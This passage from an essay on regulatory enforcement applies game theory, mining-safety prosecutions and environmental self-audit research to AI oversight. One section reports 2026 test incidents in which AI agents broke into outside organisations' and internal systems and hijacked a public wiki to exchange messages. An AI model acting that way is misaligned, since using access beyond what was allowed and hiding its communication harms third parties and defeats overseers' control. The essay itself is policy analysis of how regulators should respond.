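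The new strategy did worse than most against opponents that always defect, because it kept giving them another chance. But the paper's historical example suggests that governments sometimes do something similar. The United States and China never agreed on who was to blame for the violence at Tiananmen Square in 1989, yet they resumed cooperation after a limited period of mutual punishment.

### Waiting for a second bad signal

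A regulator could also wait for a second sign of trouble before retaliating. If an honest firm has a 5 percent chance of looking evasive in any round, and the errors are independent, it has only a 0.25 percent chance of looking evasive in two given consecutive rounds. The second sign has to come from a different source, though, because a broken test will produce the same wrong result twice.

In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber tested how people handle such errors. They recruited 384 people at Harvard to play repeated prisoner's dilemmas for money. After each round there was a 7/8 chance of another, so games lasted about eight rounds on average. In the main treatments, the computer reversed each player's choice one time in eight. Players knew when this had happened to their own choice, but not whether a partner's defection was deliberate.

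Cooperating cost a player 2 units and gave the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8 units, depending on the treatment. At the lowest benefit, where always defecting was the only equilibrium, people cooperated 32 percent of the time. At the higher benefits they cooperated 49 to 61 percent of the time, and after a partner's first defection they kept cooperating in about two-thirds of cases. In a treatment with the highest benefit but no errors, they kept cooperating in only 42 percent of cases. After cooperation broke down, players at the highest benefit returned to it 32 percent of the time with errors and 19 percent without. Many said they had given their partner the benefit of the doubt.

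The researchers then estimated how many points each strategy would earn against the mix of strategies people had used. The ratio in the table is the partner's gain when a player cooperates divided by what that player gives up.

| Strategy | Ratio 1.5 | Ratio 2 | Ratio 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always defect** | 3.7 | 8.5 | 21.0 |
| **Tit-for-tat** | 2.4 | 8.7 | 29.0 |
| **Retaliate once after two defections in a row** | 1.5 | 8.7 | 29.7 |
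| **Give up for good after one bad round** | 3.0 | 8.4 | 24.0 |
| **Give up for good after two bad rounds in a row** | 2.4 | 9.0 | 27.9 |
| **Defect first, then give up for good after three bad rounds in a row** | 2.3 | 9.5 | 28.9 |

In Scholz's payoffs, complying costs the firm $1 million and the agency's leniency saves it $2 million, a ratio of 2. At that ratio, patience helped slightly, but forgiveness did not. The best strategy that people used was to overlook one bad round but stop cooperating permanently after two in a row. Forgiveness did better when cooperation was worth more. A regulator therefore has most reason to be patient and forgiving where a good relationship produces much more safety than a hostile one.

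FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one successful replication of the experiment. However, the players were strangers playing for small sums, and the last row of the table suggests one way companies could differ from them. At a ratio of 2, a player who cheated first and then relied on other players' patience would have earned the most. Hardly any players tried this, but a company with expert advisers and billions at stake might.

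A more basic weakness of waiting for two bad signals in a row before retaliating is that a firm can evade every other round without being punished. With Scholz's payoffs, the firm would pay an average of $1.5 million a round instead of $2 million. The agency would prevent 75 tons, no more than in a permanent legal battle.

### Punishment when nobody has cheated

In 1984 the economists Edward Green and Robert Porter studied cartels whose members cannot see how much the others sell. They see only the market price, which falls both when a member secretly sells more and when customers buy less. In the model, members keep their sales low, but whenever the price drops below a set level they start a price war, competing normally for a fixed time. Nobody cheats, because cheating makes a price war more likely. Weak demand still starts price wars, and members go through with them even though they can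 work out that nobody cheated, because cheating would become profitable if they called them off.

Scholz's payoffs show how damaging this can be. Suppose the agency can never find out what the firm did and sees only a warning sign, which appears in 10 percent of years when the firm complies and 60 percent of years when it evades. After each warning sign, the two fight a legal battle for a fixed number of years and then start over.

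Evading saves the firm $1 million now and raises the chance of a legal battle by 50 percentage points. With a w of 0.8, a battle must cost the firm at least $1 million/(0.8 × 0.5), or $2.5 million, more than continued cooperation to deter evasion. A four-year battle costs about $2.4 million more and a five-year one about $2.6 million, so it has to last five years. A firm that always complied would then spend a third of its time in legal battles. If better monitoring changed the chance of a battle to 2 percent for a compliant firm and 80 percent for an evading one, a two-year battle would be enough, and the compliant firm would spend only 4 percent of its time in battles.

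Unlike the cartel members in the model, officials can usually investigate, and when they can establish the facts, they don't need to punish an innocent company. But some AI incidents will remain unexplained. If someone copies a model's weights and the access logs are missing, officials may never learn whether the developer was careless. They could require a fixed period of extra security checks after any unexplained incident of this kind, without accusing the company of wrongdoing. If they waived the checks whenever a company seemed honest, a careless company would have a reason to keep poor logs.

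### Letting someone else settle the facts

When two sides disagree about what happened, a neutral third party can give them a shared answer to act on. In Boyd and Mathew's model, a player who thinks the other has defected asks an arbitrator to decide. If the arbitrator agrees, the accused loses its good standing and accepts a round of punishment; otherwise, the accuser does. Both players follow the ruling even if they think it is wrong, and cooperation then resumes.

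The arbitrator can make some mistakes, but random rulings would not work. With Scholz's payoffs, a correct ruling allows the agency one justified strict round, which prevents 25 more tons than mutual cooperation. A wrong ruling obliges the agency to tolerate a round of evasion, which loses 50 tons. When errors are rare, arbitration is worthwhile for the agency if the arbitrator is right more than two-thirds of the time. In Boyd and Mathew's main example, which had a higher benefit from cooperation, the arbitrator had to be right about 75 percent of the time when errors were rare and 80 percent when they were common.

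For AI, the neutral body could be a small panel of technical experts that the regulator and the developers choose together before any dispute arises. If the Commission appointed the experts alone, a developer might not see them as neutral. Courts are neutral but slow, and judges would need the same experts to explain the evidence.

### Handling one ambiguous result

Suppose a developer reports that its model refused 98 percent of requests for help with hacking. Officials repeat the test and find that it refused 81 percent. The developer may have lied, but the two teams may also have used different versions of the model or different instructions.

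Officials should ask a developer for an explanation before calling its report false. They can send the developer their raw results and request a reply within a week. If the danger is urgent, they should still impose a restriction immediately.

They should also *separate fact-finding from sanctions*. One team works out with the developer's engineers why the results differ and writes down its findings. Other officials then decide whether to impose a penalty. An investigator who has already proposed a fine has a reason to prefer the explanation that justifies it. The engineers will also bring lawyers if they are negotiating a fine during the investigation.

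If the two sides still disagree after two weeks, they should ask the neutral panel to settle a narrow question of fact, such as whether the developer tested the version it released. Public officials, not the panel, should decide how serious the breach was and what to do about it.

If the panel finds that the developer tested an older version by mistake, the developer should be able to accept a penalty without admitting bad faith. It would sign a statement that it tested the wrong version, repeat the test, and pay for the officials' extra work. If the panel finds that the officials made the mistake, they should admit it and make amends. They could correct the record as publicly as they raised the concern, pay the developer's costs, and handle its next request first.

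Finally, officials should *cap the length of each sanction*. If they impose extra checks for three months, the checks should end then unless new evidence or a failed check justifies a new decision. A cap limits the damage if the finding was wrong, and it gives the company a reason to wait instead of retaliating by withholding information.

### Evasion disguised as error

A developer that knows officials forgive mistakes can disguise its evasions as mistakes. In a study that Scholz cites, many workplace-safety inspectors recalled at least one firm that had earned their trust and then used the lighter inspections to secretly evade the rules. Some of the Harvard players also said they cooperated at first and then defected, hoping their partners would blame the computer.

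Officials can make it harder to pass off cheating as an accident by counting faults over a longer period instead of waiting for two in a row. Suppose an honest developer has a 5 percent chance of an accidental fault each month, while an evasive one has a one-in-three chance of cheating each month and always calls it an accident. If officials investigated every developer with three or more faults in a year, they would investigate about 2 percent of honest developers and 82 percent of evasive ones.

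They should also look at whom the errors favour. If each error were equally likely to help or hurt a company, the chance that eight in a row would make its models look safer would be less than 1 percent. Such a run is a reason to investigate, but not proof of cheating, because some honest errors also tend to make models look safer. A badly designed test, for example, is more likely to miss a dangerous ability than to detect one that doesn't exist.

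A developer that claims that an incident was an accident should support the claim with records made at the time, such as test logs and messages between engineers. If the developer invents an explanation, that counts as concealment.

The most useful safeguard is to take away whatever the company gained, without deciding whether it meant to cheat. If a faulty test let a developer launch three weeks early, it should wait three extra weeks before its next launch. In the formula for generous tit-for-tat, this makes the payoff for cheating (t) equal to the payoff for mutual cooperation (r), which raises the limit on forgiveness from one half to one. That result holds only for faults that officials discover. They could take back more to make up for undiscovered faults, but that would be harsh on a company that made an honest mistake. Officials could instead take back only the gain and add extra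 checks for a fixed period, which would discourage evasion but which an honest company could pass.

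## Holding the relationship together after a disaster

A regulator and a company can get over a misread test result because few other people care about it. After a disaster, bereaved families, unions, journalists and ministers all get involved, and many of them want someone punished. *Regulation and the Role of Trust* (Gunningham and Sinclair, 2009) compares the mines inspectorate in New South Wales, Australia, before and after a coal-mining disaster in 1996. The inspectorate was extremely lenient before the disaster and much tougher afterwards.

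### Inspectors who announced their visits

Neil Gunningham had first studied the inspectorate in the 1980s, after asbestos-related disease killed several people connected with a mine at Baryulgil. Inspectors there routinely warned managers before visits, which gave them time to clean up and disguise the worst breaches. The inspectors were reluctant to prosecute even when they had evidence of gross violations. Gunningham called this approach "negotiated non-compliance" and thought it came close to capture.

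Little changed over the next decade. In the seven years before the 1996 disaster, 33 people died in the state's coal mines and no prosecution followed. The mining unions called prosecution a "dead duck". Companies liked the arrangement, and Gunningham and Sinclair found no sign that trust between managers and inspectors was ever at risk. But it was easy for companies to trust inspectors when they had little to fear from reporting a fault.

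### Four deaths at Gretley

In 1996 four miners at the Gretley colliery broke through into old, flooded mine workings and drowned. The companies running the mine had relied on a government department's plans of the old workings, which were badly wrong. A judge ruled that this did not excuse the companies, because they had their own duty to check. She convicted two companies, two former mine managers and a surveyor. The managers had to prove that they had taken proper care, and she found that they had not. In 2006 an appeal court cleared the surveyor but upheld the findings against the others.

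The main mining union wanted a tougher approach, and the state's Labor government was receptive. In 1998 the government set up an independent investigations unit, made up mostly of former police officers, that was much more willing to treat a breach as a crime. The state won 33 prosecutions between 1999 and August 2008, including some against individual managers.

Mining companies objected most strongly to punishment without fault. Prosecutors did not have to show that a manager had been reckless or had meant to break the rules. Managers told the researchers that someone was almost automatically guilty after an accident, even if they had been careful and hardworking. The government had supplied the faulty Gretley plans, which probably strengthened the companies' objection. *Prosecution for OHS* (occupational health and safety) *Offences* (Gunningham, 2007) quotes a judge in the Gretley appeal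 who said that prosecutors in such cases customarily asked for half of any fine.

Unions and some academics thought the industry was overreacting. Gunningham and Sinclair reply that managers who believe they are at risk will act on that belief whether or not it is reasonable.

### What managers and inspectors said

To find out how the change had affected safety work, the researchers visited 13 mines belonging to three companies. They spent two days at each and interviewed about a dozen people, from general managers to miners. These 151 interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes each and took place in private, with a promise of anonymity. The researchers also interviewed 12 people in corporate management, 10 inspectors and 8 union officials.

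Managers and inspectors agreed that mines had stopped sharing information freely. One inspector said that 10 to 20 percent of the time, managers refused to talk without a lawyer present. Companies now brought in lawyers at the start of an accident investigation, which they had rarely done before Gretley. Inspectors said they took longer to work out what had happened and sometimes never found the underlying cause. One mining company complained that the industry had to wait more than two years for the lessons of a fatal accident, because everyone involved in the prosecution stayed silent until it ended.

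The inspectors became defensive too. Many stopped giving advice, because a company might later cite it in its defence, and replaced conversations with formal notices. Some experienced managers left, according to their professional association, and companies reported that candidates were turning down the posts that carried legal responsibility for safety.

Both sides also had reasons for mistrust besides prosecution. Companies said the department had gone back on informal promises about new rules, for example on the use of certain diesel equipment underground. Some inspectors had included managers' private remarks in official letters. Inspectors often found basic breaches at mines that had just passed the company's own audit, and one inspector accused some companies of "covering up flaws" while making huge profits.

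Managers who might face prosecution have a reason to say that prosecution harms safety, and an industry research programme helped pay for the study. Inspectors had less reason to side with the companies, so their agreement makes the account of lost information more convincing. Their agreement does not establish that miners were less safe. Gunningham and Sinclair found no credible statistics on that question, because injury records were unreliable and there were too few deaths to show a trend. The prosecutions had not coincided with better safety, but any benefit might have taken longer to appear. Baryulgil also shows that inspectors can have an open relationship with a mine and still fail to protect its workers.

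### A middle path for prosecutors

Three or four successful prosecutions a year is not many, but Gunningham and Sinclair argue that a handful is enough to deter companies if officials choose the right cases. They objected that the state chose cases by whether someone had died. Managers who had exposed workers to serious danger, even deliberately or recklessly, seldom faced charges if nobody was hurt.

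Gunningham proposed that officials instead consider the size of the risk, the company's record and how far it was to blame. He proposed that they prosecute only where there was intent, recklessness or conduct well below what one could reasonably expect. The table compares this proposal with what the state had done.

| Case | Before Gretley | After Gretley | Gunningham's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
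| **Someone dies, and the manager made a reasonable mistake** | No prosecution | Prosecution likely | No prosecution |
| **Someone dies, and the manager was reckless** | Prosecution very unlikely | Prosecution | Prosecution |
| **Nobody is hurt, but the manager recklessly exposed workers to grave danger** | Prosecution very unlikely | Prosecution rare | Prosecution |
| **Nobody is hurt, and a company with a good record makes a minor mistake** | Advice | Usually advice | Advice |

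The third row matters most for AI. A regulator that punishes recklessness only after a catastrophe acts too late, and must choose the punishment when public anger is greatest.

A minority of inspectors already worked roughly this way, despite their department's instructions. They gave advice first, warned a mine in advance if they were considering serious action, and became tough with managers who would not cooperate. Mines that dealt with these inspectors reported high trust. Most engineering inspectors had also kept good relations with the engineers at the mines. They held meetings, usually every quarter, where nobody took minutes and engineers could raise problems without fear of prosecution. The inspectors put attendance at 95 to 100 percent. These inspectors may have had easier mines or more agreeable colleagues, so their success does not prove that the method would work everywhere.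 But it suggests that people who meet often can keep trusting each other even while their superiors are fighting.

The middle path also needs political support. The unions wanted managers punished, while employers were campaigning to weaken the law and had already lost a constitutional challenge to it. This resembles the compliance trap that Parker found in Australian cartel enforcement. Gunningham and Sinclair are a little more hopeful, because a mining regulator can sometimes count on the unions when employers attack it. They warn against relying on this, since power in the industry has shifted back and forth with the price of coal. They suggest that, in all but the worst cases, families and companies meet to discuss the harm and how to repair it. A family that wants a conviction may not accept a meeting instead.

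### Sago and the rush to appeal

The United States also got tougher after a mining disaster, mainly through larger fines. In January 2006 an explosion at the Sago mine in West Virginia killed 12 miners. That June, Congress passed a mine safety law that allowed fines of up to $220,000 for flagrant violations. The previous maximum had been $60,000. The Mine Safety and Health Administration then raised its ordinary penalties in 2007.

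Mine operators responded by contesting many more violations, from about one in twenty before the increase to about one in four by 2009. Their appeals went to the Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission, a small independent body, which had a backlog of about 16,000 cases by early 2010.

Higher fines made many more appeals worthwhile, which explains much of this. If an appeal costs an operator $1,000 in legal fees and on average halves the fine, it is worth appealing any fine above $2,000. An appeal also postponed any finding that a mine had a pattern of violations. Congress and the agency had made the penalties more severe, but the resulting appeals made them slower and less certain.

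An AI regulator would probably have too few cases to build up a queue like this. But a developer can afford to contest every one, and a single appeal could last through several generations of models. A legislature that raises fines after a disaster should therefore also pay for the lawyers and judges needed to impose them.

### When toughness helps

This does not justify returning to the Baryulgil approach. Gunningham reviewed the research and found little or no evidence that almost never prosecuting makes workplaces safer. In Western Australia, an official report found that inspectors often identified breaches but seldom took formal action beyond giving directions. Companies that wanted to cut corners therefore had no reason to take the inspectors seriously.

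Disasters also seem to make other mines more careful. In *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining* (2015), Gowrisankaran and colleagues studied American mines in the same state as a disaster. A disaster elsewhere raises what a mine's owners expect an accident to cost them, without changing the rock or gas in their mine. Afterwards, these mines had fewer accidents but produced less per hour of work. This is evidence that mines can become safer under more pressure, and that greater safety reduces their output. It is harder to tell how much of the pressure came from inspectors and how much from frightened miners, managers and insurers.

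Extra routine inspections may add little. American law requires inspectors to visit every underground coal mine at least four times a year, so a lack of visits cannot explain poor results. In *Data Mining Mining Data* (2004), Kniesner and Leeth tried more than 200 versions of a statistical model of mine injuries and chose the one most favourable to the regulator. Even that version gave little evidence that enforcement was reducing injuries. All the mines in the study were regularly inspected, so it could not show how dangerous they would become without inspections.

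According to Gunningham, prosecution works best against people who have calculated that they will gain by breaking the rules, and it affects small and medium-sized firms more than large ones. Companies that see themselves as responsible may come to resent the regulator and resist it if they are prosecuted. He also warns against prosecuting middle managers for decisions made by more senior people, just because the managers are easy to convict. AI developers are large and generally see themselves as responsible, so a regulator should be particularly careful to establish who decided what before it punishes anyone.

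### AI agents in other people's systems

AI regulators have not yet faced a disaster on the scale of Gretley, but the incidents of summer 2026 strained their relations with developers in some of the same ways. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, which had happened during a test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it "a significant security incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*).

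Two days later Anthropic began searching its own test records for anything similar. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that, in 141,006 test runs, the company's Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems three times since April. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the first day of the search, notified the organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. By then it had reached two of the three, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Meta also disclosed that its models had hacked real systems during tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

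One company's disclosure led a competitor to find and publish three more incidents within nine days. In New South Wales, the mining industry had waited more than two years for the lessons from a death. The AI companies could move this quickly only because they were willing to publish before they knew what a regulator would do with the information.

Commission officials confirmed on 31 July that both companies had told the European Commission about the incidents before telling the public, Foo reports in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The European Parliament's lead member on AI still complained of learning about the Hugging Face break-in from a corporate blog. A company that reports through the proper channel can still look secretive to politicians if officials do not pass the news on.

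OpenAI was slower to go public about another episode. In the spring, its agents had taken over a German website that anyone could edit and used it to exchange messages. OpenAI acknowledged this after Reuters reported it, citing a research publication and two people familiar with the matter. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Files EU Report After AI Agents Hijacked German Website* (2026) describes the argument that followed. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said that incident reports must explain in detail what a company intends to do and must not be a formality. OpenAI said that the industry had no established standard for disclosing such behavior. Both points seem fair, and together they give the Commission a reason to publish a standard.

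Candid reports also gave critics more to criticize. OpenAI's August technical report on the Hugging Face incident disclosed that the company's agents had also broken into some of its internal systems, and Axios led its coverage with the warning signs that OpenAI had seen weeks earlier. Anthropic listed precautions that could have prevented its incidents, such as checking beforehand whether its tests could reach the internet. Engineers need this information, but an investigator could use it as evidence of negligence.

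The AI Office was not satisfied with the documents the two companies had volunteered, and in October it sent them formal requests for information. Constantin reports that the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, described requests to the most advanced developers about security, outside evaluation and monitoring how people use models. One question was whether developers run their models in environments that the models cannot break out of. On 9 October the European Commission also convened a special meeting of its scientific panel of 60 independent experts to discuss incidents in which developers had lost control of a model.

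On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic (summarised in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The investigations could open in December or slip to January. In October the Commission had asked both companies for more detail about the incidents and whether any EU-based organisations had been affected. A Commission spokesperson would say only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

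### Whether the AI Act covers a failed test

The Commission may not have the power to punish the two companies for the incidents. The AI Act exempts research activities, and both companies were testing models at the time. Lawyers quoted in October thought the exemption put such tests outside the AI Office's authority. But Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the Commission's plans said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

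The exemption may fit some of the incidents better than others. Anthropic described one of its three models as an internal research model and identified the other two as Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos 5. The claim that a test is only research seems weaker if the developer already sells the model or is about to. A court would have to decide which tests the exemption covers.

If the exemption covers every test, a developer could be careless with its most dangerous experiments and owe the AI Office nothing, even after an agent damaged someone else's systems. If the Act instead makes a developer liable for whatever goes wrong in a test, the developer has a reason to test less, or to avoid the realistic tests that are most likely to reveal a danger. The law could avoid both problems by exempting the research but requiring developers to contain it properly and report any escape.

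In Gretley, the mining companies had trusted the government's plans, and the judge held that they should have checked them. Anthropic attributed its incidents to a misunderstanding with the outside firm that helped run its tests, in which both believed that internet access was closed when it was open. A judge who followed Gretley would probably still hold the developer responsible. Under Gunningham's test, investigators would have to ask how far its precautions fell short of those a careful developer would have taken. The industry had no agreed standard for such precautions, which is a reason to show restraint in the first case and to write a standard before the next.

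### What the Commission's next step would teach developers

Other developers will draw conclusions from what the Commission does, and some may have had incidents that nobody else has noticed. Before the AI Office gained its powers, Christoph argued that its choices in the first months would shape how seriously developers took the code of practice. Its choices probably also affect how much developers disclose.

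If the Commission closed both cases without explanation, developers would learn that disclosure is safe. They might also learn that it hardly matters what they disclose, since officials had called the first documents inadequate and then done nothing. The Commission could avoid this by publishing what was missing from the documents, what the companies later supplied and what they had changed.

*If the Commission opened formal proceedings*, what developers learned from it would depend on the reason it gave. They could accept an investigation into incomplete answers, because a company can avoid one by answering fully. An investigation into the incidents themselves would look more like a penalty for reporting them, especially to a company that had searched its own records. The Commission could reduce this impression by announcing that the companies came forward voluntarily and that it would take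 this into account, and then doing so.

If a regulator imposed a large fine for an accident that a company had reported, hiding accidents could become cheaper than reporting them. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20 percent chance that outsiders will discover a hidden incident, and expects a €200 million penalty if they do. Hiding it then costs €40 million on average, so a €50 million fine for a reported incident would be too high, even if it seemed reasonable on its own. The chance of discovery may be low in practice, given that two of the organisations Claude entered had not noticed.

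If the Commission fined a company for ignoring a known danger, developers would learn a more useful lesson. The warning signs at OpenAI are a reason to ask who saw them, what those people understood at the time and whether anyone decided to continue anyway. Signs that look obvious afterwards may have been a few lines among thousands of test records. If managers understood the risk and continued, a fine would fit the middle path. The Commission should explain that it is punishing the decision to continue, so that developers don't think the company was fined for writing about the risk.

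The regulator could accept binding commitments from the companies to meet containment standards for tests, allow independent checks of those standards and report any escape by a deadline. Developers would then learn that a candid report leads mainly to work on fixing the problem. This seems the best outcome if the companies' replies to the regulator prove honest and no one knowingly ignored the danger. Critics would call it lenient, and they would have a point if officials never checked that the companies kept these commitments.

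If the Commission fined companies and a court then ruled that the exemption applied, the companies would learn that they could have refused to cooperate. The Commission would do better to seek commitments on tests whose legal status is doubtful and ask legislators to settle the matter. It could still fine a company for misleading answers.

The Commission should also avoid treating the two companies alike just because their incidents happened in the same summer. Anthropic stresses several differences, including that it found its incidents through its own review and that its models used access that had already been left open. A company has an interest in describing its case as milder, so investigators should check these claims. But if the claims hold up and both companies receive the same treatment, other developers will conclude that they gain nothing by looking for their own faults.

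### What to settle before a disaster

All these decisions would be harder if people had died. Officials would be writing rules for the investigation while politicians demanded a culprit and the company's lawyers told its engineers to say nothing. A regulator should agree on the main rules in advance with developers, groups that speak for the public and, if possible, the main political parties. The parties' agreement matters because a government that never accepted the rules may abandon them within a week.

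As with a disputed test result, the team that investigates the causes of a disaster should not decide on penalties. It should also publish what other developers need to know, with a first report due within perhaps 30 days. Having a separate enforcement unit is not enough. New South Wales had one for mines, and some inspectors were glad to hand stubborn mines over to it, but managers stopped talking even to ordinary inspectors because they feared that what they said would be passed on.

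The team that looks for causes should also be independent of the regulator, so that the regulator doesn't investigate its own mistakes. The government's plans helped to cause the Gretley disaster, and an AI regulator could make a comparable mistake, for instance by approving a test environment that turned out to be unsafe.

**What evidence is protected.** Engineers should be able to tell the first team what they did and what they now think went wrong, without the second team using their words against them or their employer. This protection should also cover a company's own analysis of the causes. It should not cover test logs, internal messages and other records that existed before the disaster, because otherwise a company could shield damaging evidence by handing it over. Anyone who lies to investigators should lose the protection.

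The company should have to preserve all its records from the moment it learns of the incident. Officials should tell engineers plainly where the protection ends, because a promise made in Brussels would not bind an American court.

**What always leads to a penalty.** Some conduct should bring enforcement action whether or not anyone was hurt:

- destroying evidence or lying to investigators
- letting a test continue after learning that a model has reached real systems without permission
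- running a dangerous test while knowing that it lacks the required containment
- punishing an employee who warned of the danger.

In Europe the penalty would usually be a fine. The regulator should impose it on whoever made the decision, often the company's leadership and seldom the engineer on duty.

The rules should be just as clear about what will not lead to a penalty. If a developer met the agreed standard, reported the incident promptly and fixed the cause, officials should not fine it, however bad the outcome. They could still restrict the model, and the victims could still claim compensation. Bereaved families may find this hard to accept, especially if they first hear of it after the disaster. Families should have a right to question the company's leaders in person and to read the findings before the press does.

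For negligence that falls between these cases, officials should weigh the size of the risk and the company's record, as Gunningham proposed. They could test the rules by asking each developer and several outside critics how they would have classified the incidents of 2026. If the answers differ widely, the rules are still too vague to rely on after a real disaster.

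## Getting problems reported before an inspector finds them

Most faults never cause a disaster, and the developer is usually the first to know about them. A regulator with a few dozen staff will find only a small share by itself, so it needs developers to search for their own faults and report what they find.

### Why companies avoid looking

In the 1990s the Coors Brewing Company paid for a costly environmental review of its brewery in Golden, Colorado. The review found that spilled beer was producing illegal ethanol emissions. Coors disclosed this, and the state sought more than $1 million in fines, although officials would never have known about the violations without the review.

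Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000), in *Environmental Self-Auditing*, explain that a company that investigates itself creates documents and informs employees, and either can lead a regulator to faults the company has not fixed. Anthropic took a similar risk when it searched its test records in July 2026, since at least two of the organisations its models had entered had noticed nothing.

### Two fines for the same fault

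Suppose a fault will cause €10 million of harm. The regulator has a 20 percent chance of finding it if the company has never looked for it, and a 40 percent chance if the company has looked and left a paper trail.

The usual way to set a fine is to divide the harm by the chance of detection. If a fault does €10 million of harm and has a 40% chance of being detected, the fine is €25 million. A company that knows about the fault then expects to pay €10 million, so it will fix the fault if that costs less than the harm. But a company that has not looked expects to pay only €5 million for the same fault, so companies can lower their expected fine by not looking.

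Raising the fine to €50 million corrects this for the company that has not looked, which now expects to pay €10 million. But a company that has looked expects to pay €20 million for any fault it leaves alone, which is twice the harm and another reason not to look. Pfaff and Sanchirico's solution is to keep the high fine and offer a lower one to companies that report:

- fine for a reported fault = harm
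- fine for a fault the regulator finds = harm ÷ chance of detection if the company has not looked

In the example, these fines are €10 million and €50 million. A company that finds the fault will report or fix it, because hiding it costs €20 million on average.

The table adds some invented numbers. There is a 50 percent chance that the fault exists, a search costs €1 million, and fixing the fault costs €4 million. Each figure in the table is the company's average cost.

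| What the company does | One fine of €25 million | €10 million if reported, €50 million if found |
|---|---|---|
| **Does not look** | €2.5 million | €5 million |
| **Looks and fixes any fault** | €3 million | €3 million |
| **Looks and reports the fault without fixing it** | €13.5 million | €6 million |
| **Looks and hides the fault** | €6 million | €11 million |

With one fine, the company saves money by not looking. With two, it does best to look and fix what it finds.

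In the model, the regulator can set fines as high as it needs to, which American AI laws do not allow. California's SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation. If a developer thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the state will discover a hidden fault, the expected fine for hiding it is at most $400,000. Reporting the fault could easily cost more than that in lost sales and legal fees, even if the state imposed no fine.

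Pfaff and Sanchirico also assume at first that reports are truthful, but then point out that a company could report its minor faults to reduce scrutiny while hiding the serious ones.

They suggest two ways to reward a search without relying on reports. One is to set the fine by how the regulator found the fault. In their example, the regulator catches 30 percent of harms at companies that have investigated themselves and 15 percent at companies that have not. A revealing internal document helps in 70 percent of the first group of cases and 20 percent of the second. If the fine is one and a third times the harm when such a document turns up and eight times the harm when it does not, both kinds of company expect to pay exactly the harm. (The article gives the smaller fine as one-third of the harm, but this does not fit its own equations.)

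An AI regulator could hardly defend this scheme in public, because a developer whose files proved that it knew about a dangerous fault would pay a sixth as much as one that didn't know.

The other suggestion, which Pfaff and Sanchirico call inverse negligence, seems more useful. The regulator adds a penalty for a fault that the company would have fixed if it had looked. For example, a developer can easily check whether a test environment has internet access. If its agent escapes because nobody checked, the regulator should increase the fine.

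### What happened when polluters reported themselves

Since 1995, the EPA has offered to reduce fines for companies that report their own violations. Under its audit policy, the agency waives the part of a fine that reflects the seriousness of a violation if the company finds the violation through systematic auditing, reports it within 21 days, corrects it (normally within 60 days), prevents it from happening again and cooperates throughout. A company that meets the other conditions but found the violation some other way gets a 75 percent reduction in that part of the fine.

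Nearly 3,500 facilities reported violations under the policy between 1997 and 2003. In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short (2008) matched facilities that had reported themselves with others that had not, but that were in the same industry and had the same numbers of inspections, violations and enforcement actions in each of the previous two years. They followed 19,986 facilities, 688 of which had reported themselves, for up to five years.

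The researchers counted accidental releases of toxic chemicals, such as those from ruptured tanks, because regular audits should prevent some of them. After a facility reported itself, its releases fell by 20 percent compared with those of similar facilities. Clean Air Act inspections of these facilities fell by 17 percent, although the EPA had not promised fewer.

Nearly all of this came from facilities with clean records over the previous two years. Their releases and inspections both fell by 23 percent. Facilities with recent violations showed no clear improvement, and inspectors did not visit them less often. The version published in 2011 also concluded that self-reporting facilities improved and that the reduced scrutiny was justified.

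Matching cannot rule out that a new manager or a richer owner led a facility both to report itself and to prevent leaks. The facilities also supply the figures for accidental releases, but if auditing had made them more candid about leaks, reported releases would have gone up.

Stafford (2007), in *Should you turn yourself in?*, studied hazardous waste and also found that facilities were less likely to be inspected after reporting their own violations. But in her data, facilities with poor records gained more than those with good ones. She suggests that companies may be able to use reports strategically to reduce future enforcement. If so, a company with a bad record could report a trivial violation and get fewer inspections.

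The kinds of violation that companies reported partly support this worry. Pfaff and Sanchirico's *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004) found that violations reported under the policy were typically minor. *Corporate self policing and the environment* compared 551 companies that used the policy with 551 that the authorities had caught breaking environmental law. Companies used the policy mostly to report that they had failed to file required reports, and less often to report illegal emissions or permit breaches.

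Researchers disagree about whether inspections encourage companies to report their own violations. Stafford found that frequently inspected facilities were more likely to do so, while *Corporate self policing and the environment* found no evidence of this effect. Every company in that paper's comparison group had already been caught, so both groups may have had plenty of attention from inspectors, which could explain the result.

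*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) studied facilities covered by the Clean Air Act. It found that companies were more likely to keep their promises to police themselves if regulators watched them and their competitors closely but had not explicitly threatened them with sanctions when they made the promise. Companies with a history of poor compliance were less likely to follow through. Leniency for companies that report their own problems seems to work alongside inspection rather than replace it.

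An AI regulator should consider both the developer's record and the seriousness of the problem it reports. If a developer with a record of accurate reporting discloses a serious fault, officials can reasonably ask it fewer routine questions. But if a developer with a poor record reports that a document was late, that gives them no reason to stop checking its security.

### When leniency becomes an amnesty

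Critics of these policies fear that companies will break the rules, keep the profits and confess only when someone is about to catch them. Suppose a developer gains €10 million by skipping a test and thinks there is a 50 percent chance of an inspection. If it can wait until officials announce the inspection, then confess and repay only the gain, it breaks even when inspected and otherwise keeps the €10 million, so skipping the test earns it €5 million on average.

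American states have tried different degrees of leniency. By 2000, 21 of them had passed laws that kept companies' environmental audits out of evidence, and some also gave immunity for violations that companies found and corrected. Guerrero and Innes compared industries across states from 1989 to 2003. Keeping audits out of evidence and granting limited immunity tended to reduce toxic pollution, but sweeping immunity increased it, because companies had less reason to prevent violations. States that passed sweeping laws may have differed in other ways too, but the result fits the theory. Regulators should reduce penalties enough to reward companies for looking for violations, but still penalize the violations they find.

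The EPA limits its discount because it can always take back what the company gained from the violation. It also excludes several kinds of violation from the discount. An AI regulator could copy some of these exclusions but would need to change others.

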